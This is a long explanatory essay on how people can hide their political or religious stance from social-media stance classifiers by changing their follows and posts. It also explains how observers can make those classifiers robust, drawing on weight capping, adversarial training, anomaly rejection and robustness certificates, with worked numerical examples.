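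How much a text revealed depended a good deal on its subject. Arguments about religion on Debate.org were nearly as revealing as political ones, at 74.2, while sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The texts GPT-4o was most confident about contained words such as "abortion" and "tax", but also "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music.

Editing only some posts works poorly against the voting method. If an evader makes 35 of 40 posts too vague to classify, the model can ignore those and infer the stance from the five that remain clear. Added follows might outweigh the old evidence, but vague posts add no evidence for the opposite stance.

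These results probably overstate the risk for a reserved user, because everyone in the study had either declared a party or been active in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues also measured party alignment in the United States, which is broader than a stance on one topic. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and an observer today could use a stronger model.

### Changed follows against a classifier that also reads posts

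No published experiment appears to have changed people's follows and then tested a stance classifier that also uses their posts. In the closest test, Dogan and colleagues tried to mislead two models that infer where Twitter users live from the words in their tweets and the accounts they mention. The data covered about 9,000 users and 370,000 tweets, or roughly 41 tweets per user.

Typos and extra tweets that named a particular city had little effect on these models, but adding tweets that mentioned random users reduced the models' performance by almost half. So changing the network can mislead a model that also reads text, at least when the model relies heavily on the network.

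The researchers increased each user's tweets by 10 to 50 per cent, or four to 20 new tweets for the average user. The timelines in Aldayel and Magdy's stance study are much longer, so a 50 per cent increase there would mean writing nearly 1,300 tweets. Dogan and colleagues note that mentioning random people can amount to spam, and suggest contacting friends, celebrities and local organisations elsewhere instead.

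Stance may be harder to hide by changing follows when the classifier also uses posts. Suppose a linear classifier gets +1.4 from a user's posts and +0.8 from their follows, for a total of 2.2. The user then follows enough opposing accounts to lower the follows score to −0.9. A classifier that used only follows would now give the wrong label, but the combined score is +0.5, which still reveals the stance. The follows score would have to reach −1.4 to cancel the posts.

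The 2025 classifier by Niu and colleagues is another obstacle because it discards irrelevant posts by followed accounts. Following an obscure stranger whose account has a large weight in a linear model would probably add nothing to this classifier's input. A preacher's posts might pass the filter if they address the same questions as the atheist's, because the filter rates relevance, not agreement.

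### Deleting later and never posting

A classifier that uses current data codes an unfollowed account as 0. A platform that keeps a record of past actions could instead code an account as 1 if the user has *ever* followed it. The invented atheist from earlier had a score of 1.0 based on follows. Unfollowing the atheist writer, with a weight of +0.9, lowers the public score to 0.1, and following the account that posts Bible verses lowers it to −1.0. The score based on the platform's record stays at 1.0 after the first change and falls only to −0.1 after the second.

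If the user had never followed the writer, both scores would be −1.0. Waniek and colleagues likewise say their removal heuristic would still work against the platform's owner if users treated it as advice on what *not* to post or follow. Abstaining avoids the problem of retained history but still has the general weakness of removal.

Abstaining also requires people to know beforehand that a post would be revealing, whereas they can delete one after they find out. Waniek and colleagues imagine an assistant that warns users before they post something that would expose an opinion or give a false impression of one. It would help new users most, because someone with a ten-year-old account has already made most of the follows it would have warned about.

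Outsiders can also keep copies of a user's past posts. When Dogan and colleagues used the SemEval dataset for their 2022 paper, the test set still contained all 1,249 tweets, including those from accounts that had disappeared by 2019. Researchers could no longer collect those accounts' follows and timelines, but they still had the text of the tweets.

Additions also leave a history. A platform can see when a user followed 25 religious accounts, and whether they unfollowed them all a week after a visa interview. Spreading the changes over several months would make the pattern less obvious but leave the real stance exposed for longer.

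### Effects on other topics

Following an account to hide one opinion may change how a classifier labels another. In their supplement, Waniek and colleagues examined this for atheism, feminism and Hillary Clinton. They took the 1,000 features that most strongly indicated each stance on each topic and counted how many appeared on the lists for two or three topics. Among the top 25 features, the only overlap was one feature shared by Clinton and feminism. The overlap grew as they included more features, so they advise evaders to limit the number of changes, and conclude that this is likely to keep the effect on other topics small.

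Overlap is only a rough guide to whether a prediction will change. An account outside the top 25 for a second topic can still have some weight there, and small weights add up. If 25 new follows each have a weight of −0.06 on the second topic, they lower that score by 1.5, enough to flip a user who started at +1.0, even though the overlap is zero. Conversely, a shared account with a weight of −0.5 would not change the label of a user who started at +3.0.

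The count also ignores direction, because it combines the features for both stances on each topic. The one feature shared by Clinton and feminism could push a user towards the same side on both topics or towards opposite sides. The count may also cover fewer changes than it seems to. The supplement's explanation of its chart suggests that the top 25 includes about a dozen features from each side, but an evader who adds 25 features takes them all from one side and so goes further down that side's list.

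Another problem is that many accounts had no chance to overlap. The five topics have 1,747,649 followed accounts when each topic is counted separately, but only 1,365,075 different ones, so at least 72 per cent of the different accounts occur in the data for just one topic. A classifier for any other topic would have no column for them, and their absence does not show what weight they would have had in a larger sample. The problem could be smaller for the accounts at the top of the lists, which may be more widely followed than most.

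In a simple, direct test, the researchers could have made the changes recommended for atheism, run the classifiers for feminism and Clinton on the altered profiles, and counted the labels that changed.

Closely related topics are likely to behave worse than these three. Waniek and colleagues warn that hiding an opinion about a political candidate might accidentally expose one about immigration. Because opinions on different topics are often correlated, an evader who copies the follows of a right-wing politician's supporters will tend to look as if they hold those supporters' other views too. In *Applying the Ego Network Model to Cross-Target Stance Detection*, Tacchi, Jamadi Khiabani and colleagues (2024) used people's social networks to predict their stances on targets the classifier had not been trained on. The more numerous but less intimate connections were more useful for this than close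 ones, and planted follows would presumably be among the less intimate ones.

The link between topics also works in reverse, because unaltered opinions can reveal a hidden one. Suppose a quarter of a population is atheist, and 90 per cent of atheists support legal abortion, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. An observer who learns nothing about religion from a profile but sees clear support for abortion can raise the probability of atheism from 25 per cent to

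0.25 × 0.90 / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.45) = 40 per cent

To prevent this, the evader would have to disguise their view on abortion as well, and then perhaps the views associated with that one.

### What other people make of the changes

Waniek and colleagues did not test their methods on human readers. They speculate that people would notice little, because people and classifiers interpreted follows very differently in their survey. This would hurt someone hiding a stance from an employer, but help someone who wants to mislead software without alarming friends.

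The survey results themselves are more mixed. The table shows some follows that the classifier treated as strong evidence of a stance, and the share of participants who would have assumed the same stance.

| Followed account | Stance according to the classifier | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | for Clinton | 95% |
| A pastor who promotes baptism | against atheism | 91% |
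| Richard Dawkins | for atheism | 81% |
| Sri Sri Ravi Shankar, a spiritual leader | against atheism | 63% |
| Stephen King | for atheism | 49% |
| A neuroscientist | against Clinton | 17% |
| A private individual with the profile text "A&N" | against feminism | 5% |
| A self-described explorer | against Clinton | 3% |

An atheist who follows the pastor will look religious to nearly everyone, as well as to the classifier. A Clinton supporter who follows the explorer will surprise nobody, but the account is so obscure that following it may not mislead the observer's model. The follows most likely to mislead an unfamiliar classifier are therefore often the ones people are most likely to read as endorsements. Stephen King is a useful exception, because he has a large following and a clear weight, yet nearly half of the participants thought that following him meant nothing about religion.

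These answers come from strangers who knew only one fact about an imaginary person. A close friend of the atheist might assume the connection to the pastor was a joke or a research interest. An acquaintance or a new colleague knows less about the atheist, and so is more like the people in the survey.

Mentions are usually more conspicuous than follows, since they appear in the user's posts, and the person mentioned may well reply. The owner of a followed account can react too. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes a field experiment in which bots followed users who had reposted Fox News or MSNBC. Each bot appeared to share the user's politics, oppose them or have none. The main result was that people block accounts from the other side. A celebrity with millions of followers is unlikely to notice one more, but a private individual might look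 at the evader's posts and block the account. On Twitter, a block also ends the follow, which removes the feature the evader added.

### What the changes do to the user's feed

Someone who follows 25 accounts they disagree with will see more posts they disagree with. Waniek and colleagues point out that this could expose people to other views, whereas unfollowing accounts might separate communities further. They also say simulations can't predict the outcome.

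Experiments on exposure to opposing views have produced conflicting results. The best-known, Bail and colleagues' 2018 study, found that exposing Twitter users to such views increased political polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts that kind of result with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation (dislike of political opponents). The review notes that the Facebook experiment used news outlets for its opposing content. The two experiments also differ in platform and in what they measured, so the choice of source may not explain the difference. Still, an evader choosing between a conservative newspaper and a conservative campaigner has some reason to prefer the newspaper.

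Both experiments differ somewhat from evasion. An evader follows accounts on the other side in order to be misclassified, has little interest in their posts and may scroll past them. The evader may also choose the accounts that most strongly indicate the opposing stance, whose posts could be more extreme than a typical sample of opposing opinion.

The effect probably depends on the age of the account. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, created Twitter bots with no political behaviour of their own and had each begin by following a different news source. The politics of these first connections strongly affected what the bots later saw, and partisan accounts, especially conservative ones, tended to gain more followers. A few planted follows could therefore shape a new user's whole account. For someone who already follows 600 accounts,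 25 more make up only 4 per cent of the list, though they will take up a larger share of the feed if they post often.

Twitter users can limit this drawback by muting an account, which hides its posts from their feed without ending the follow. An outsider still sees the follow, but Twitter has a record of the mute and could treat it as a sign that the follow isn't sincere.

Rewriting posts to disguise their stance may also put them in front of a much less friendly audience. He and colleagues designed their program to help writers reach people who disagree with them, not to protect privacy. They assume that platforms use stance to decide who sees a post, but they haven't tested this on a real platform.

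### A checklist

These checks, in roughly increasing order of effort, help to judge whether a stance is hidden:

1. **Starting point.** Confirm that the classifier recovered the stance *before* the changes and did better than guessing the most common view.
2. **Other classifiers.** Test the altered profile on models trained on different people, including at least one that isn't linear. Look at the score as well as the label, since an extreme score for the opposite side can be a clue in itself.
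3. **Posts.** Give a current language model the posts without the follows, and then both together. Pay most attention to the few posts about which it is most confident.
4. **History.** Repeat the test with every deleted post and unfollowed account restored. If the stance returns, the changes offer little protection from the platform or from anyone with an old copy.
5. **Related topics.** Compare the labels on several neighbouring topics before and after the changes, and ask whether the unaltered ones point back to the hidden stance.
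6. **People.** Show the profile to someone who doesn't know the user and ask what they would assume. Then ask whether the user can live with the answer.
7. **Time.** Run the tests again after a month or two, when some planted accounts may have vanished and new follows and posts have accumulated.

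## Making the classifier harder to mislead

An observer who expects people to plant follows can change the classifier in response. The observer may be a government agency or a researcher who wants an accurate measure of polarisation. Waniek and colleagues did not test any defence, and neither has any well-known study of stance classifiers that use follows, mentions or links, although a less prominent one may have. The best evidence comes from detectors of malicious Android apps and spam accounts, where opponents can also change the features that the detector uses.

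### Capping the weights

One simple defence limits how much any single feature can count. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tests this on Drebin, a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps from features coded as present or absent, such as the permissions an app requests. The capped version solves the same training problem as an ordinary support vector machine, with one extra condition for every feature k:

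lower limit ≤ w_k ≤ upper limit

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) restates the method and notes that the right limits depend on the application.

Capping the size of every weight at c works because no single change can then move a user's score by more than c. If the score is s, flipping the label takes at least s/c changes.

The user in the earlier worked example follows accounts with weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the bias is zero. Three strong opposing follows lower the score from 3.0 to −0.1. If the observer caps every weight at 0.5 in absolute value, the first three weights fall to 0.5 and the user starts at 2.1. Each strong opposing follow then lowers the score by only 0.5. The score is 0.1 after four follows and −0.4 after five, so the cap raises the number needed to make the score negative from three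 to five.

The cap helps by making the weights more equal. Halving every weight would not help, because the user's score and the effect of each new follow would shrink together. An observer would normally retrain the classifier with the cap instead of just trimming the old weights. Retraining can move some of the lost weight to other accounts that indicate the same stance. If the user also follows five accounts whose weights rise from zero to 0.2, the score becomes 3.1 and the user needs seven opposing follows to mislead the classifier.

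The Android experiment used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative features and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless apps. They then let an attacker who knew the weights alter the malicious apps. The ordinary detector's success rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes, while the capped detector's fell to that level only after 15. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5 times.

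A third detector averaged 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80 per cent of the training apps and half of the features. Averaging also evens out the weights, though less than a cap does. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary detector, about 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in the capped one. Without an attack, the averaged detector found over 96 per cent of the malicious apps and the other two found slightly fewer, so the cap reduced accuracy only slightly.

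### What a cap could cost a stance classifier

A cap could do more harm to people whose stance shows in only one or two follows. Suppose a supporter follows a campaign account with a weight of +1.0 and three others with weights of −0.2 each. Their score is +0.4, so the label is right. With a cap of 0.5, the score falls to −0.1 and the label is wrong, even though the user hasn't hidden anything.

On follows, the 2022 classifier was right only about one percentage point more often than the common-label rule. A cap that lowered its accuracy by two points would make it less accurate than the rule, though it might still find more people with the less common view. But a cap might improve accuracy on such a small dataset, where some large weights are due to chance. The Android results don't show which would happen, because those detectors trained on 30,000 apps at a time.

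Evaders can also adapt to the cap. The attack mostly added features against the ordinary Android detector, but tended to remove them against the capped one. The researchers had tuned the upper and lower limits separately, and the features typical of malicious apps got larger weights than those typical of harmless ones.

The same could happen with follows. If the observer caps "in favour" weights at 0.5 and "against" weights at 0.2, the user in the worked example can flip the label with 11 additions, or with four removals and two additions. Unequal caps are also a problem for a stance classifier because people on both sides may want to hide. An opponent who wants to look like a supporter can still add follows worth 0.5 each, while their existing "against" follows count for at most 0.2 each. A malware detector doesn't have this problem, since nobody wants a harmless app to look malicious.

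An evader on Twitter also has more freedom than a malware writer. A malicious app must still work after it is modified, and each change to its code risks breaking it. Following 15 accounts takes a couple of minutes and doesn't affect how the evader's own account works. The cap's main benefit may therefore be that a profile with many planted follows is easier to notice.

### Using features that are harder to change

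An observer could ignore the features that users can most easily change, but this may make the classifier less accurate. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a malware detector that used only features an attacker could add but not remove found noticeably less malware than the other detectors, even without an attack.

For stance, the closest equivalent is a user's list of followers, which the user cannot simply add to. But followers were the weakest network feature in Aldayel and Magdy's 2019 comparison. They are also not completely secure, because spammers can buy followers with chosen characteristics on black markets, as Concone, Gaglio and colleagues point out in *AdverSPAM*. An ordinary person who wants to hide a stance is less likely to do this than a professional spammer.

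### Training on altered profiles

In adversarial training, the observer makes altered copies of the training profiles, keeps the true labels and trains the classifier on them. For a linear classifier, the observer can calculate the worst case without making copies. Let G_r be the sum of the r largest gains available to a user, where a gain is the amount by which one change moves the score towards the wrong label. The training penalty for that user becomes

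max(0, 1 − y · score + G_r)

With three changes allowed, the user in the worked example has available gains of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, so G₃ is 3.2. The user's original score of 3.0 is well above zero, but an evader could lower it to −0.2. The penalty at that score is 1.2, and training can reduce it most easily by shrinking the largest weights. In a linear model, adversarial training therefore has much the same effect as capping the weights.

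Training on copies can also show which accounts become less useful to the classifier. In the earlier naive Bayes example, two supporters of atheism and 30 opponents follow a preacher, which gives the follow a weight of ln(3/31), or −2.3. If the observer adds copies of 28 other atheists, changed so that they follow the preacher, the weight becomes ln(31/31), which is zero. Evaders then gain nothing by following the preacher, but the classifier also loses a good way to recognise honest believers.

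The defence works best if evaders make the changes that the observer expected. Concone and colleagues tested this on detectors of Twitter spam accounts. Their attack adjusted 19 numerical features, such as the share of an account's posts that mention someone, until a spammer looked genuine. They tried it on 12 detectors, which were simpler and more complex versions of several standard classifiers. The attack deceived the detectors in 97 to 98 per cent of cases on average, depending on which model they used to plan the changes.

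They then retrained the detectors on examples made with a standard method that follows the slope of the model's error. Retraining greatly weakened an attack that works in almost the same way as this method, but it hardly affected AdverSPAM, probably because AdverSPAM produces quite different profiles. They left random forests and ridge regression out of the test because the method doesn't work on them.

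If a stance classifier is trained only on profiles with the 25 strongest opposing follows, an evader could mislead it by following the next 25 accounts instead, or by mixing follows with unfollows. Training on a wider range of changes would cover more of these tactics, but the classifier would also give less weight to more of the accounts that reveal honest users' stances.

### Rejecting implausible profiles

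An observer can also look for profiles that an ordinary user is unlikely to have. AdverSPAM shows how an evader can prepare for this check. Many account features depend on one another, so changing them separately can produce a combination that no real account could have. For example, the share of posts with mentions is the number of mentions divided by the number of posts, so deleting a post can change several features at once.

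The attack identifies pairs of features that come from the same raw data and draws the straight line that best fits each pair among real spammers. The altered account must stay within a margin of that line:

m · x_i + q − margin ≤ x_j ≤ m · x_i + q + margin

Here x_i and x_j are the two features, and m and q are the line's slope and intercept. Concone and colleagues describe one spammer who would mainly have to lower two values. The share of posts with mentions would have to fall from 1 to 0.84, which the spammer could do by replacing some posts with versions that mention nobody. The average reputation of the spammer's followers would have to fall from 0.75 to 0.20, which would require different or additional followers.

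These rules don't apply directly to a list of follows, since a user can change one follow without changing any other. But real follows are related too. Someone who follows one Baptist pastor will often follow another, so an atheist who adds a single pastor may stand out. An evader can reduce this risk by following a group of accounts that real believers tend to follow together.

Concone and colleagues tested two ways of rejecting suspicious accounts. The first, called Magnet, trains a neural network to reproduce normal data and rejects any account that the network reproduces badly. With an error threshold above 0.3, Magnet did nothing to stop the attacks. A very low threshold stopped them, but the researchers warn that it would also reject many genuine accounts.

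The second defence accepts a "genuine" label only if the detector is confident enough. It became effective against AdverSPAM at a confidence threshold of about 0.75, and Concone and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. Their plots show how often the attacks succeeded at each threshold, but not how many genuine accounts the defence rejected, so it is hard to judge whether the recommended range is a good compromise.

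Under the confidence rule, a stance classifier would leave some people unlabelled. An evader can respond by making more changes. If a logistic regression model must be 85 per cent confident before it labels someone as "against", the score has to fall below ln(0.15/0.85), or about −1.7. If the next three accounts available to the user in the worked example have weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, the user would need six follows instead of three. People with genuinely mixed follows would also go unlabelled, and they have no reason to follow more accounts.

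### Discounting recent or isolated follows

A planted follow is often newer than the rest of a profile. The observer could therefore multiply each follow's weight by a factor that grows with its age, such as

min(1, t/90)

where t is the number of days since the follow. A follow would count fully after 90 days.

The three planted follows in the worked example have a combined weight of −3.1. After 30 days, they would lower the score only from 3.0 to about 2.0, and the label would not flip until day 88. This delay could stop someone who changes their profile a week before a visa interview, but not an evader who starts four months earlier.

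The observer also needs to know when each follow began. The platform has this information, but an outsider may have to compare copies of the follow list made at different times. Mentions are easier to date because posts are dated. The drawback mainly affects new users, whose follows are all recent. Their scores stay close to the bias, so the classifier will tend to give them the same label whatever they believe. Its labels will also be slow to reflect a change in somebody's views.

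The observer could discount isolated follows, where a user follows an account but few of the others that its followers usually follow. For each account, the observer could list the ten others that its followers most often follow. If a preacher's typical follower follows four of those ten and an evader follows only one, the preacher's weight could fall to a quarter for that evader, from −1.1 to about −0.3. This resembles the graph defences that delete links between dissimilar users, and it shares their drawback of penalising people whose follows are honest but unusual.

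An evader can get around the discount by following the whole group. This takes more changes, but the extra follows also help the evader, since the accounts people usually follow along with the preacher probably indicate opposition to atheism too. The discount would therefore hinder someone willing to add three follows more than someone willing to add 25. No test of either discount on stance classifiers seems to be available, so the figures here only illustrate how such rules would work.

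### Guarantees from random copies

A cleverer evader might still defeat any of the defences described so far. A robustness certificate rules this out up to a stated number of changes. For a linear classifier whose weights are known, the observer can calculate one exactly by adding up the r largest gains available to the user. If the total is smaller than the score, no r changes can flip the label. In the worked example, this guarantees the label against two changes without the cap and against four with it.

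For more complicated classifiers, the observer can use randomised smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of a profile, classifies each one and gives the user the most common label. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, developed a version for data in which most entries are zero. It uses separate probabilities for changing 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s, and it certifies additions and deletions separately.

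The separate probabilities matter because a follow table is mostly zeros. If every 0 had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a 1, each user in the atheism data, which has 375,695 columns, would gain over 3,700 random follows, far outnumbering a real list of a few hundred accounts. Random deletion is less destructive, so the simplified example below uses only deletion.

Suppose each follow has a probability d of disappearing from a copy, and the classifier labels a share p of the copies as "in favour". If an evader adds r follows, all of them disappear from a copy with probability dʳ. Such a copy is no different from one made from the original profile. The share labelled "in favour" must therefore remain at least

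p · dʳ

If the evader instead removes r follows, a similar argument gives a minimum share of

1 − (1 − p)/dʳ

The label is safe as long as the minimum is above one half. The table shows the results for p = 0.95 and d = 0.8.

| Changes | Minimum share after additions | Minimum share after removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

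The certificate covers ten removals but only two additions, even though adding follows was the more effective method in the 2022 experiment. Protecting against 25 additions would require a deletion probability above 0.97, even if the classifier gave every copy of the original profile the same label. Someone who follows 602 accounts would then have only about 16 left in a typical copy, which would give the classifier very little evidence from which to infer a stance.

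A certificate guarantees that a label won't change, even if the label is wrong, as when the classifier mistakes an atheist for a believer. It also applies only to a classifier that has already been trained, so it doesn't protect against altered profiles in the training data. Within its limits, however, knowing how the defence works doesn't help an evader, who can change the label only by making more changes than the certificate covers.

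In practice, the observer has to estimate p from a large sample of copies, and a sound certificate uses a cautious lower estimate. The sampling adds computation for every user, which could be considerable for a platform with millions of them.

### Anticipating what users will do

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game. The observer chooses a classifier first, and people then change their features if the benefit of a better label exceeds the effort or expense of changing them. A good classifier in this sense is accurate after people have responded.

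Suppose supporters of a topic are willing to make changes that lower their scores by up to 1.0, and the boundary between the labels is zero. Every supporter with a score between 0 and 1.0 can then pass as an opponent. An observer who foresees this can move the boundary to −1.0. A supporter who starts at 0.6 can reach only −0.4, so the classifier still labels them "in favour".

But an honest opponent at −0.5 now gets that label too, and would have to follow more accounts on their own side to correct it. If everyone knew the rule and responded to it, the labels could be accurate, but honest people would be changing their profiles just to avoid being mislabeled.

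Most Twitter users won't change their accounts in response to the classifier, because they don't know it exists or don't care what it infers. If 20 evaders scored between 0 and 1.0 before changing their accounts, and 90 honest opponents score between −1.0 and 0, moving the boundary from 0 to −1.0 corrects 20 labels but makes 90 correct ones wrong. It also helps opponents who want to look like supporters, since one at −1.2 has to raise the score by only 0.2 instead of 1.2.

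The observer therefore needs to estimate how many people on each side will alter their profiles and how much effort they will make. The survey by Waniek and colleagues gives some indication of who wants privacy, but they didn't ask how many accounts people would follow, at most, to get it. The budget in their definition of the problem could represent that limit if someone measured it. An evader may not know where a secret classifier's boundary lies, which is another reason to leave a margin.

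### When many people alter their profiles

One evader has almost no effect on a classifier trained on thousands of people. If many people alter their profiles and the observer then retrains the classifier on those profiles, their evasion also poisons the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. The effect depends heavily on how the observer labels the training users' stances.

If the labels come from what people write, an atheist who follows preachers may still get the correct label. The observer can then use such users as adversarial training examples without having to create any. In the preacher example, 28 real evaders would have the same effect as the 28 artificial copies.

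Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose 40 supporters and four opponents of atheism follow Richard Dawkins. With the same formula, following him has a weight of ln(41/5), or +2.1. Now suppose 28 of those supporters follow enough religious accounts to make an old classifier label them as opponents, and the observer trains a new classifier on these labels. Dawkins would then appear to have 12 supporters and 32 opponents among his followers. The weight would become ln(13/33), or −0.9, so following Dawkins would count as a sign of religious belief even for people who had changed nothing.

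Some current stance labels are vulnerable to a milder form of this problem. Niu and colleagues labelled many users in their 2026 dataset partly by whom they follow, so planted follows could influence the labels as well as the features. The annotators also considered these users' posts, which gives some protection when the posts are clear.

An attacker with access to a fake-account detector's training data can relabel some fake accounts as genuine or insert records that imitate real users. People who only want to hide their stance don't usually have such access, but an organised group could create many accounts with misleading posts and follows. If the observer collected these accounts, they would enter the stance classifier's training data as apparently genuine people.

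A common countermeasure compares each training user with the five most similar users and changes the user's label if at least four of them have the other one. This can correct records that an attacker has relabelled, but it could introduce errors when many users disguise their profiles. An atheist who was correctly labelled from their posts, but whose follows now look religious, would resemble believers. The program would then change the correct label to the wrong one, so the planted follows would make both the user's follows and their label misleading. Honest people with unusual profiles could be mislabelled in the same way.

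The observer could flag these users for a person to check, or give them less influence in training, instead of relabelling them automatically. With either option, an attacker can still create groups of similar false accounts that support one another's labels.

Bots can distort the data even if nobody is attacking the classifier. In the vaccine part of the dataset by Niu and colleagues, bots make up about 26 per cent of the labelled users, and 85 per cent of the bots support vaccines. This raises support from about 64 per cent among the humans to 69 per cent among all labelled users. Removing bots before training would help, but experts who checked the bot labels found them about 90.5 per cent accurate, so the observer would also remove some people and keep some bots.

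### What a fair test would include

A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it, as happened with several of the graph-cleaning methods. In a fair test, the evader must therefore know about the defence and be able to choose changes with it in mind. For example, the evader should reconsider removals if the observer caps weights, and should be allowed to wait if the observer discounts new follows.

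Varying what the evader knows is also useful. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* compares three attackers. One knows the malware detector's weights, another trains a substitute detector on a separate set of 30,000 apps, and the third knows only how common each feature is among malicious and harmless apps, and changes the features with the largest difference first. Testing against the first attacker shows how badly the defence could fail, while the second is closer to the position of someone hiding from a secret stance classifier.

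The third attacker was less effective at first, but after many changes its malicious apps had nearly the same features as harmless ones. No classifier could then separate them well from those features alone. Likewise, if an atheist's follow list becomes indistinguishable from a believer's, choosing better weights won't help, and the observer needs other evidence, such as posts or older copies of the profile.

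The tester should report accuracy on unaltered profiles next to every measure of robustness, because a classifier that ignored the profiles would look perfectly robust even if it were inaccurate. Ignoring the profiles may partly explain the convolutional network's resistance in the 2022 experiment. The tester should also report results for each topic and both stances, and look separately at people with new accounts or mixed follows, who are likely to suffer most from caps and discounts.

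The number of changes matters too. A single result after 25 follows can hide the difference between a defence that fails after three and one that fails after 20. The Android researchers averaged their detector's performance over every number of changes up to a maximum. They then chose the caps that gave the best value of

accuracy without an attack + 0.01 × average performance under attack

on data kept separate from the final test. The small factor of 0.01 ensured that they wouldn't give up much ordinary accuracy for better security. An observer who expected many evaders would choose a larger one. For stance, the tester should count only changes that alter a feature, and report additions, removals and combinations of the two separately.

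Finally, the test should include retraining by the observer. The tester could let 1, 10 and 30 per cent of users alter their profiles, retrain the classifier on the altered profiles and measure the errors for everyone else. Doing this once with correct labels and once with labels from the old classifier would show how much of any increase in errors comes from wrong labels.

The dataset by Niu and colleagues is one possible starting point, since it is public and has separate bot labels. However, it has only 32,603 follow links between the labelled users, or about 1.4 per user, so a tester would need fuller follow lists. The test would also have to focus on users whom the annotators labelled mainly from their posts and profile descriptions.
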